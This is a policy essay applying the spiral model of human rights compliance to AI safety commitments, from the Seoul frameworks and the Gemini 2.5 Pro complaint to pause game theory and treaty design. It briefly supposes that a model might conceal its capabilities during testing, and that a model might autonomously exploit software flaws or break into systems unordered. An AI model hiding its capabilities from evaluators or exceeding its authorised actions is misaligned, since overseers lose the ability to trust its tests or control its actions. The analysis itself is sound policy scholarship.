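When Risse, Ropp and Sikkink revised the spiral model in 2013, they named five scope conditions to explain why some governments keep their human rights promises and others, such as Tunisia's, stop halfway. Nobody seems to have applied the full list to governments' promises on AI. Doing so requires a good deal of judgement, but it shows where the comparison between human rights and AI holds and where it fails.

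### The five conditions

The revised theory predicts that democracies will comply more often than authoritarian states. Risse and Börzel reason that courts can force a democratic government to comply, and that shaming works because respect for human rights is already built into its institutions. Sanctions and rewards may backfire in a democracy, which can take them as an insult, but may work better than shaming in an autocracy. Only part of this applies to AI. Critics in a democracy can sue, publish and vote, but they can't accuse their government of betraying a long tradition of testing AI models before release, because no democracy has one.

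A state also needs the means to enforce its decisions. Risse and Börzel call the lack of such means limited statehood, and apply the term to regions or policy areas rather than whole countries. Even southern Italy qualifies, because the Italian state struggles to enforce the law against the mafia there. By the same reasoning, a rich country with hardly any officials who can test an advanced model has limited statehood in AI policy, even if it collects taxes effectively.

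Compliance is easier if the people who make a promise are also the people who must keep it. A government can use a single chain of command to order its army to stop torturing prisoners. It often has less control over local police, and less still over private citizens. The theory therefore distinguishes centralized from decentralized implementation. It also distinguishes "rule addressees", who accept a rule, from "rule targets", whose conduct has to change.

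Material vulnerability is how badly outsiders can hurt a government or company. Sanctions threaten Guatemala or Kenya more than the United States or China, just as a boycott costs a small firm relatively more than a big oil company. Powerful targets are vulnerable too, but Risse and Börzel doubt that sanctions alone could make them comply.

Social vulnerability depends on how much a government wants to be a respected member of a group, and on how much that group cares about the norm. Governments that are unsure of their standing, or want to improve it, may be especially sensitive to social pressure. But a government with enough standing can promote a rival argument, as several Asian governments did when they answered Western pressure on human rights by invoking "Asian values".

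### Five governments compared

The table applies these conditions to four major powers and to Canada, the smaller signatory that has endorsed every declaration. The first word in each cell is a judgement about whether the condition makes compliance with promises on frontier AI more likely, and the rest is one piece of evidence. Much of the evidence on companies comes from reporting by TIME, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers.

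| Condition | United States | China | United Kingdom | France and the EU | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Helps: California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework | Hinders: police detained or questioned about 300 lawyers and activists in 2015 | Helps: parliamentarians publicly accused Google of breaking a promise | Helps: EU law imposes duties on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models | Helps: opposition parties and the press can criticise the government freely |
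| State capacity | Mixed: the federal testing centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader | Helps: companies' safety practices largely reflect state regulation | Helps: the AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget | Helps: companies that sign the EU's code must give its AI Office their safety frameworks | Mixed: it has funded a safety institute, but its AI bill lapsed in January 2025 |
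| Implementation | Hinders: four leading companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause | Hinders: Z.ai had published no safety framework by June 2026 | Hinders: Google gave the state's testers a model only after releasing it | Hinders: Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026 | Hinders: Cohere's safety framework scored 8 percent, the lowest of twelve |
| Material vulnerability | Hinders: most of the leading AI companies are American | Mixed: it needs advanced chips that the United States restricts | Hinders: it reportedly delayed AI rules to stay in step with Washington | Mixed: France wants AI investment, but companies want the European market | Mixed: an American order cut it off from two leading models in June 2026 |
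| Social vulnerability | Hinders: only Paraguay joined it in voting against the UN panel's members | Mixed: it seeks standing at the UN but has founded its own AI organisation | Helps: several prime ministers have wanted to lead on AI safety | Helps: France convened both Paris meetings | Helps: it has endorsed all seven declarations |

Shame seems likely to work best on Britain, France and Canada, but these governments have the least control over the technology because companies build most of the leading models elsewhere.

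Under the spiral model, states are also more likely to comply when they are materially vulnerable to outside pressure. In the 1970s, for example, the United States Congress cut off military aid to Chile to support a human rights norm. On AI, however, the United States has the most leverage over other governments and opposes common international rules. Britain and Canada are vulnerable to American pressure, but it pushes them away from the standards they endorsed.

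The ratings for implementation are open to dispute, especially for China. The Chinese government could probably make its companies publish safety frameworks quickly if it wanted to, so the absence of these frameworks may be due more to its preferences than to a lack of control. The US order against Anthropic's models also suggests that the US government can control AI companies when it wants to. Implementation is decentralized partly by choice, because these governments have let companies decide much that they could require by law.

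### When companies have to comply

A government that signs an AI declaration is usually the rule addressee, which makes the commitment, while companies are the rule targets, which have to change their behavior. Ministers, legislators, inspectors and managers can therefore each delay or weaken the rule. Risse and Börzel expect compliance to be harder when it depends on bargaining between separate actors, and harder still along a supply chain. For example, a company that lets anyone download its model has little control over what other developers do with it.

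Frontier AI is still an easier case than some others in the 2013 volume. Alison Brysk's chapter covers female genital mutilation, a custom that very large numbers of families have to give up, while perhaps a dozen companies make the most advanced AI models. A government can also get companies to make promises themselves, as the White House did in 2023 and the Seoul hosts did in 2024. Each company is then both addressee and target, which should make compliance more likely.

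The United Nations Global Compact, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched in 2000, is an older experiment of this kind. Companies that join promise to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. In *Encouraging Greater Compliance*, their chapter of the 2013 volume, Wagaki Mwangi, Lothar Rieth and Hans Peter Schmitz ask how companies move from joining to complying. Joining resembles a tactical concession, since it requires little of a company and the Compact can do little more to a member than remove it from the list. But the Compact also has national networks, such as those in Germany and Australia, where managers learn from other companies and get practical training. Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz look mainly to this learning and capacity-building, rather than punishment, to change what members do.

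In the next chapter, *Business and Human Rights*, Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf apply the spiral model to companies that critics had accused of abuses. In November 1995 Nigeria's military government executed Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists who had campaigned against the oil industry's effects on their region. Campaigners organised a boycott of Shell, which lost serious revenue, according to Risse and Börzel. In 1997 Shell added support for human rights to its business principles. Deitelhoff and Wolf argue that some former violators go further and promote stricter rules for their whole industry. Such a company also has a commercial reason to do this, because it has already paid for higher standards and wants its competitors to pay too.

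Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash's *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015) compared almost 3,000 American firms between 2000 and 2010, with less encouraging results. Members of the UN Global Compact improved on superficial measures but did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental ones. So a company can move along the spiral when customers will punish a famous brand, but joining a voluntary scheme is poor evidence that it is doing so. AI companies also have famous brands, but a boycott over safety would hurt them only if customers cared how the companies test their models.

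### The White House promises of 2023

Fifteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

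The companies averaged 53.3 percent. Scores ranged from 13.3 percent for Apple to 83.3 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its word, which does not prove that the company broke it. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Other scores are too high. The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that produce neither automatically got full marks.

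The average also does not show how much the promises changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the researchers' standard for sharing information with the government, and no company met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, some months after making a promise, what they did because of it. Without such reports, outsiders may credit a promise with things a company was already doing.

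### The Seoul commitments

At Seoul, the companies made a more demanding promise than any government did. Sixteen signed in May 2024 and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Keeping this promise could require a company to give up its most valuable product.

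By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Future of Life Institute later assessed nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them had signed at Seoul, and five of those (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had not.

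Publishing a framework is easier than keeping the rest of the promise. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", a phrase governments had also used at Bletchley.

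These scores measure documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. The benchmark is also severe, because aviation has had decades to develop its safety practices. SaferAI, where Stelling and her colleagues did the work, and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter rules. But anyone can check whether a framework exists and whether its wording has changed.

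Companies have changed their wording most in the promises that would have hurt them to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic, for instance, now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. The leading companies have thus accepted the norm far enough to publish rules, set up testing teams and answer criticism, but they have rewritten rules that threatened their market position.

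### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

One company, Google, has had to defend itself publicly against the charge of breaking its Seoul promises. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government and at Seoul. A product manager explained on 3 April that the release was "experimental", but days earlier Google had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google published a short summary 22 days after the release and a more detailed 17-page document on 28 April. It mentioned outside testers in that document but did not name them.

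On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The press reported that 60 parliamentarians supported it, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including peers, two bishops and members of the devolved legislatures. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and say which governments and outside experts had tested each model and when.

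Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company told TIME that it had shared the model with three named testing firms and the AI Security Institute, although the institute got it only after release.

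Google's defence rests partly on vague wording, but its critics had the stronger argument. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, but did not promise to publish a report on the day of release. They did promise to assess risks before deployment and to disclose how governments were involved, if at all. Google did not disclose this for five months, and calling a model "experimental" when anyone can use it defeats much of the promise's purpose.

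The case meets more of the conditions for entrapment than most cases involving governments. Critics quoted Google's promise, and Google answered within its terms. But naming the testers of one model was a very small step, and there is no public sign that Google accepted the letter's broader demands at the time. Google published its detailed report four months before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it, though earlier criticism in the press might have.

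Other companies also avoided keeping their promises by reclassifying a product. OpenAI, for example, published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". PauseAI UK's director said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British politicians have more influence over a company whose managers they can summon and whose staff live among their voters, so social vulnerability may depend on where a company is located as well as on its reputation.

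### Speed

The spiral took about fourteen years to succeed in Chile. The parliamentarians' letter appeared 157 days after Google released the model, which is fast for a political campaign, but the public had been using the model all that time. Two years after the Seoul summit, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser. A promise that took effect only after ten years of pressure from critics would come much too late for such a model.

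Some harms may also leave no second chance. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a biological weapon developed with the help of AI. In the human rights cases, critics documented one abuse after another until the government gave way. If the first serious AI failure could be irreversible, critics would have to win before it happened, when they had no victims to point to and the company could call the danger hypothetical.

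Rapid development does give critics one advantage. They can ask with each new model whether the company has published its tests, and so establish a pattern within a year or two.

### Rivalry

An AI company that delays a model may lose customers and staff to a competitor, and a government that requires the delay may fear losing a military advantage. A promise can therefore fail even if everyone who made it was sincere. By contrast, a government that stops torturing prisoners does not usually strengthen a rival state.

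In an invented example, two companies each decide whether to pause. Each gains 3 if both pause, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it pauses alone. Let p be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will pause. Pausing is worth 3p to that company. If a company gains 2 by continuing alone, continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so the company does better to pause whenever p is above one half. Clear promises and inspections help in this case by raising p.

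If continuing alone brings a gain of 4 instead, continuing is worth 3p + 1, which is always more than 3p, so the company will continue however much it trusts its rival. Only a penalty for continuing would change its decision, and in this example the penalty would have to be larger than 1.

The companies speak as if a lack of trust were the obstacle to a pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, they all wanted their competitors in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None offered to stop first, and they left open what would trigger a pause and who would decide. These conditions are reasonable if the companies fear pausing alone, but they would also suit companies that never expect to pause, and outsiders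 cannot yet tell which is true.

Rivalry sometimes encourages regulation, as when the companies Deitelhoff and Wolf studied sought rules for their competitors. A national law removes the competitive disadvantage between companies in the same market, but not their fear of companies abroad.

### Seeing a breach from outside

Breaches of AI safety commitments can be harder to detect than torture, which leaves victims and relatives who can testify. If a company skips a safety test, nobody may be injured for months, and only its employees will know. A company can also use a dangerous model internally before any outsider has examined it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Even honest tests may be misleading, because a model might conceal what it can do.

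Employees are the most likely witnesses to non-compliance, but they can lose their jobs for speaking. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. If governments act on it, the 2026 Paris Call's promise of confidential channels could therefore matter more than its modest place in the text suggests.

Critics caught Google because a document that should have been public was missing. But they could not tell whether the AI Security Institute had tested the model before release until Google chose to answer.

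### Incidents and domestic law

Visible incidents may bring results much sooner than the history of human rights suggests. The break-in at Hugging Face and the photographs from Abu Ghraib both drew a political response within months. But incidents produce demands faster than they change conduct, and supporters of a rule have to act before attention moves elsewhere.

Domestic law is a more dependable shortcut. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the normal limit to 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice gives companies 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. These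 rules make breaches easier to see and subject competitors in the same market to the same duties. They also let regulators enforce compliance through ordinary legal means, without years of shaming.

But the fines are small for companies of this size, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as breaking a framework. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules also has a reason to write vague ones. As the legal deadlines approached, the leading companies published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

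The Seoul commitments may have helped these laws indirectly. They encouraged more companies to write frameworks, and California legislators could then require something much of the industry had already accepted in principle. This influence did not depend on shaming, and it is hard to separate from the example of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit.

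## Many signatures on a weak text or few on a demanding one

Campaigners who want the next AI declaration to matter have limited time and access to diplomats. They can either help persuade nearly every government, including the United States and China, to accept a text with few demands, or help a few willing governments agree on a demanding one and hope that others join later. A government can endorse both kinds, as Canada has. But diplomats usually give something up for each extra signature, and campaigners who praise a weak text may find it harder to demand a stronger one a year later.

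The choice is about depth, or how far an agreement makes a party depart from what it would have done anyway. A text can therefore sound demanding and still be shallow if the governments backing it already meet its requirements, or if most of those requirements fall on others.

### The case for many signatures

Critics can accuse the American or Chinese government of breaking a promise only if that government accepted a text containing it, and for now that means a weak text. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed a general principle on human rights, and monitors in Moscow later supplied the names of prisoners to release. The Soviet government would hardly have signed a list of those names.

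A text that many countries sign also brings rivals to the same meetings. If a company or government will hold back only when it expects its competitors to do the same, an agreement among countries that have no leading AI companies does nothing to create that expectation.

Governments can also tighten a weak text once they are used to working together. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a mathematical model in which a small coalition can grow over time if its members cooperate only partially. Broad, shallow agreements in this model raise welfare more than narrow, deep ones, but do not last as long. The result concerns public goods such as a stable climate, which benefit countries whether or not they sign.

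The AI summits have so far moved away from tighter commitments as more states signed on. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley text, and ninety states endorsed the New Delhi one, but the word "safety" had disappeared by then. A weak promise can also satisfy the public, as the modest climate pledge did in Tingley and Tomz's experiment. Supporters of a broad text therefore need to explain who will tighten it and when.

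### Why good compliance can mean little

In the early 1990s, scholars whom their critics call the managerial school found that states usually keep their agreements even when nobody punishes violations. They blamed most lapses on unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that governments may choose agreements they can easily keep. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

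They support this with a model of two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. With their chosen numbers, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Their historical examples support this. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited American and Soviet missile launchers but would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both had planned. Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a plan against pollution by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

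The history of oil tankers is more encouraging. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but ships discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. From 1978 governments required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could see in port. Governments could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

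Judged this way, the New Delhi declaration will have an excellent compliance record because hardly any conduct would violate it. But Downs and colleagues concede two points that help those who rely on political pressure. They accept that deep agreements without enforcement exist, such as the treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War. They also think that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They complain, however, that nobody knows how to produce such changes in ideas on purpose. The spiral model is an attempt to explain how activists do it, though its record on treaties gives activists only modest grounds for confidence.

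Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested in 1996 that states might do better to admit only members that would rarely need to break the rules, but said they did not know whether governments had to choose between depth and broad membership. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they claimed more confidently that organisations that begin with a few committed members tend to become deeper than those that begin with many.

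### Do more members mean weaker terms?

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the claim that wider membership makes an agreement weaker to an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven states, ranked from the most to the least willing to cut pollution, vote on one limit for all. They will choose the limit that the sixth state, in the middle, prefers. If only the five most willing states form the agreement, they will choose the third state's preferred limit, which is stricter. But if states can accept different limits, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' commitments.

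He illustrates this with five invented states. Without an agreement, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. If all five join an agreement, the total falls to about 2.2, even though the fifth still emits 1.34. If the other four exclude it, the total is about 3.5, because the fifth still emits 2 and the others cut less in total.

The model makes inclusion look easier than it is. In the model, an agreement takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so the largest polluter, which in the example would prefer to be left out, cannot refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint. But the United States can refuse to sign an AI declaration and still benefit if other countries make their companies safer.

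Even so, Gilligan identifies something that the drafters of AI declarations could change. They have mostly asked every government to endorse the same text, so the least willing government limits how demanding it can be. They could instead give the heaviest duties to countries where companies build frontier models and lighter ones to the rest. But some subjects need a single rule. A shared threshold for dangerous capabilities is useful only if it means the same thing everywhere, so the trade-off is likely to return there.

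Data on real treaties also suggest that the trade-off depends on what drafters include. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They then estimated how each feature of a text affected that number, allowing for the text's subject and how long it had been open.

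| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Numerical targets deterred governments from ratifying, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Bernauer and colleagues warn that the enforcement provisions in these treaties may have been too weak to deter anyone. They recorded only whether a feature was present, not how strong it was, and the hardest problems may never have reached a treaty. The figure for developing countries is so large that it probably reflects more than the assistance, since negotiators who want every country to join are also more likely to offer help.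 They also counted every ratification equally, although one from the United States would matter more for AI than one from Iceland.

The trade-off may also weaken over time. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that it holds when a large group of states makes its first trade agreement, because their preferences differ so much, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If AI declarations are similar, advocates should worry more about a weak third or fourth text than a weak first one.

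### A worked example with invented numbers

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what someone has to believe to prefer the broad text. Suppose a text's effect is the share of the world's frontier AI development in the signatory countries, multiplied by the text's depth and the rate of compliance. Depth runs from 0, for a text that changes nothing, to 1, for one that requires every precaution its advocates want.

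| Text | Share of development | Depth | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and weak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| Narrow and demanding | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.096 |
| Broad, after tightening | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.240 |

The narrow text starts ahead by 0.024. Tightening would add 0.168 to the broad text, even though some members would leave and others would comply less. If tightening happened at once with probability p, the broad text would come out ahead when p is greater than 0.024/0.168, or about 14 percent.

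Tightening takes time, however. If it happens six years into a ten-year period, the extra effect applies for only four years, which averages 0.067 a year over the whole period. The required probability of tightening then rises to 36 percent. With a delay of eight years it is 71 percent, and after about eight and a half years the broad text cannot catch up even if tightening is certain.

The result also depends heavily on how weak the broad text is. If its depth is 0.02 instead of 0.1, its initial effect falls to about 0.014, and tightening after six years must be about 90 percent likely. The New Delhi declaration is probably closer to 0.02 on frontier safety, because it doesn't mention the subject.

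The narrow text can improve too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a major power joins it after six years, and that this would raise the share of development covered to 0.7 and lower compliance to 0.6. The broad text's required probability in the original example then rises from 36 to 45 percent.

Nobody knows the probabilities, and famous successes are a poor guide to them because people forget the framework agreements that led to nothing. The formula also leaves out any influence on countries that do not sign, which was considerable for landmines.

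### Air pollution: broad first, then tighter

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution came partly out of the Helsinki process. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had proposed a European conference on the environment as part of better relations between East and West, while Norway and Sweden wanted other countries to stop sending them acid rain. In November 1979 more than thirty countries from both blocs, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the convention in Geneva. They promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". Britain and West Germany, two of the largest polluters, had opposed anything firmer.

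The text was a treaty, unlike the AI declarations, but its main promise was about as vague. Its practical advantages over them were annual meetings of the parties and a shared monitoring programme that estimated how much of each country's pollution landed on its neighbours. In 1985, 21 countries agreed in Helsinki to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. The United States, Britain and Poland stayed out. In a 1994 protocol, governments set a different target for each country, based partly on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could tolerate. Britain accepted a cut of 80 percent by 2010.

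That sequence fits the case for breadth, and the separate targets of 1994 fit Gilligan's argument. But it is less clear that the convention caused the cuts. West Germany changed its position in 1982, after Germans became alarmed about their dying forests. Britain's target became easier to meet when its power stations switched from coal to gas. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found that countries that ratified the 1985 protocol reduced their emissions substantially, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. This is the selection problem Downs and colleagues described, in which willing states sign and then do what they would have done anyway.

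The convention may still have helped by producing measurements that governments on both sides trusted. An AI equivalent would need comparable data on tests and incidents from each country, but the UN's scientific panel has no power to demand that data.

### Landmines and cluster munitions: demanding first, without the major powers

In 1996 governments negotiated limits on landmines by consensus, and the result disappointed those who wanted a ban. Canada invited willing states to write a ban treaty outside that forum and return to Ottawa to sign it in December 1997. The United States joined the final talks but asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay, and the others refused. The treaty was signed by 122 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China.

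The treaty gave each party four years to destroy its stockpiles and ten to clear its minefields, required annual reports and set up regular meetings. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty also had some effect on states that had not joined. The United States, for example, decided in 2014 to stop using these mines outside Korea, although it dropped that policy in 2020 and restored it in 2022.

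Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland felt threatened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and withdrew from the treaty. Finland left in January 2026, eight months before it helped launch the Call for Control. States that sincerely joined a demanding agreement can therefore still leave it, particularly if a dangerous rival never joined.

Norway used a similar method against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. In February 2007, 46 governments endorsed a short, non-binding declaration in Oslo, promising to conclude a treaty by 2008 that banned cluster munitions causing "unacceptable harm to civilians". Britain endorsed it while intending to keep some of its cluster munitions, but in May 2008 it joined 106 other states in Dublin in adopting a ban that covered them.

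Margarita Petrova examines this reversal in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016). The British government had justified keeping some models by claiming they were reliable enough to spare civilians, a claim campaigners could then test. A field study in Lebanon, where Israel had used one of the models, found that many more of the small bombs had failed to explode than the manufacturer's tests suggested. Officials had accepted harm to civilians as the standard, so they could not easily dismiss the finding as irrelevant. Petrova argues that the government was trapped by its own arguments and also drawn towards the ban by the prospect of credit for leading on a humanitarian cause.

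The British case comes closer to meeting the four conditions for entrapment than any AI case involving a government. Critics used Britain's own standard against it, the government answered on the same terms, and it gave up weapons that its defence ministry wanted to keep. It is uncertain how much entrapment contributed on its own, because retired generals also publicly questioned the weapons' military value, Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled the ministry, and the treaty let its members continue to fight alongside American forces.

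The Oslo declaration was short, non-binding and vague about which weapons it covered. It worked better than most AI declarations, probably because governments had promised a specific next step by a specific year and met several times before the final talks. The major powers' absence also mattered less than it would for AI. A country can protect its farmers by clearing its own minefields, whatever China does, but testing every model built on its territory may not protect it from attacks with a model built elsewhere.

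### Where the three texts of 2026 stand

The New Delhi declaration, which both the United States and China signed, is the clearest example of a weak text with many signatures. Its promises on access and skills could still help advocates later. In the study of environmental treaties, assistance for poorer countries attracted members even to texts with specific targets. A future safety agreement could offer such countries computing power or help with testing.

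The Call for Control is narrow, with twenty endorsing states, and although its demands are much stronger, it is still fairly shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues give to depth. Most of the endorsing governments have no frontier company to restrain, and none promised to pass the testing law the Call asked for. It would become deeper if the endorsers made testing a condition for selling a model in their own countries.

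Fewer governments signed the 2026 Paris Call, but it is more demanding because the signatories promised things they must do themselves, such as protecting whistleblowers. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, so the text covers a much larger share of frontier development than the governments' own territories do. In the invented example, raising the narrow text's share of development from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple its effect to 0.288, more than the tightened broad text achieves. But if companies kept their promises only 30 percent of the time, the effect would be 0.108, barely more than the original 0.096.

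President Emmanuel Macron appears to want to start with a committed group and expand it. In an interview published on the day of the Paris meeting, he promised to promote European regulation and to press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow (Journal du Net, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants*, 2026). He was speaking largely about protecting children, and said companies would accept the principle of an audit before children could use their models. The European Union is better placed than most governments to make this strategy work, because companies that want European customers must obey its rules even if their own governments refuse to sign.

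### CeSIA and AlgorithmWatch

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that advises on policy and does technical research, helped launch the campaign for red lines in 2025. It argued then that separate national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders and that only an international agreement could (CeSIA, 2025). According to Stanciuc, CeSIA complained that the Paris Call, which sets no shared limits on risk, lacks teeth.

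France could answer that a text with limits would have had fewer signatories, and that this one remains open to more. The evidence on environmental treaties supports that answer for numerical limits, but it gives little reason to think that monitoring or a review procedure would have driven governments away. The missing procedure is therefore the part of CeSIA's complaint that is hardest to answer. According to the text on Government.nl, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents "would help", and they set no date for deciding.

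Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch raised a different objection to the Call for Control in September. He said politicians were losing control of the companies rather than the technology, cash.ch reported. He wanted the authorities to enforce existing laws, make developers liable, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

European leaders in particular find this hard to answer. Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the Call as president of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and it does not need a worldwide agreement to do so.

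But existing law leaves gaps. Laws against computer intrusion generally require intent, which a prosecutor may struggle to prove if a company's model broke into a system without anyone ordering it to. Kenya and Singapore cannot enforce European law, and the American government would have to enforce its own law against companies it wants to protect. Spielkamp's objection is stronger against governments that already have the power to act than against those that have nothing to enforce.

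Liability is one subject on which a declaration and national law could support each other. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that policymakers in Paris had committed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, but they had only recognised "the need" for legal frameworks to do so. If they had promised a draft law by a set date, AlgorithmWatch could have used the Paris Call to demand what it already wanted.

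### Drafting a promise that critics can use

Advocates can often improve a text without asking states to promise more. They should first ask states to name who will carry it out, which the Seoul plan for risk thresholds did not do. Naming one government to collect the proposals would have committed the others to very little.

The text should also give a date. For example, the Paris Call's promise on whistleblowers could be revised to read: "By 1 June 2027, each government will publish the name of the office that receives confidential reports and the rules that protect those who make them." A journalist could check this in an afternoon. As with the requirement for ballast tanks on oil ships, an outsider can see whether the required thing exists without judging whether someone acted "as appropriate".

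Dates and names are most useful if governments must meet again to explain what they did. At these meetings, governments can also revise details that will quickly become outdated. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One proposal would have states meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and some researchers want revisions every couple of months. Advocates could therefore put the duty to test in the main text and the threshold in an annex that governments revise at each meeting.

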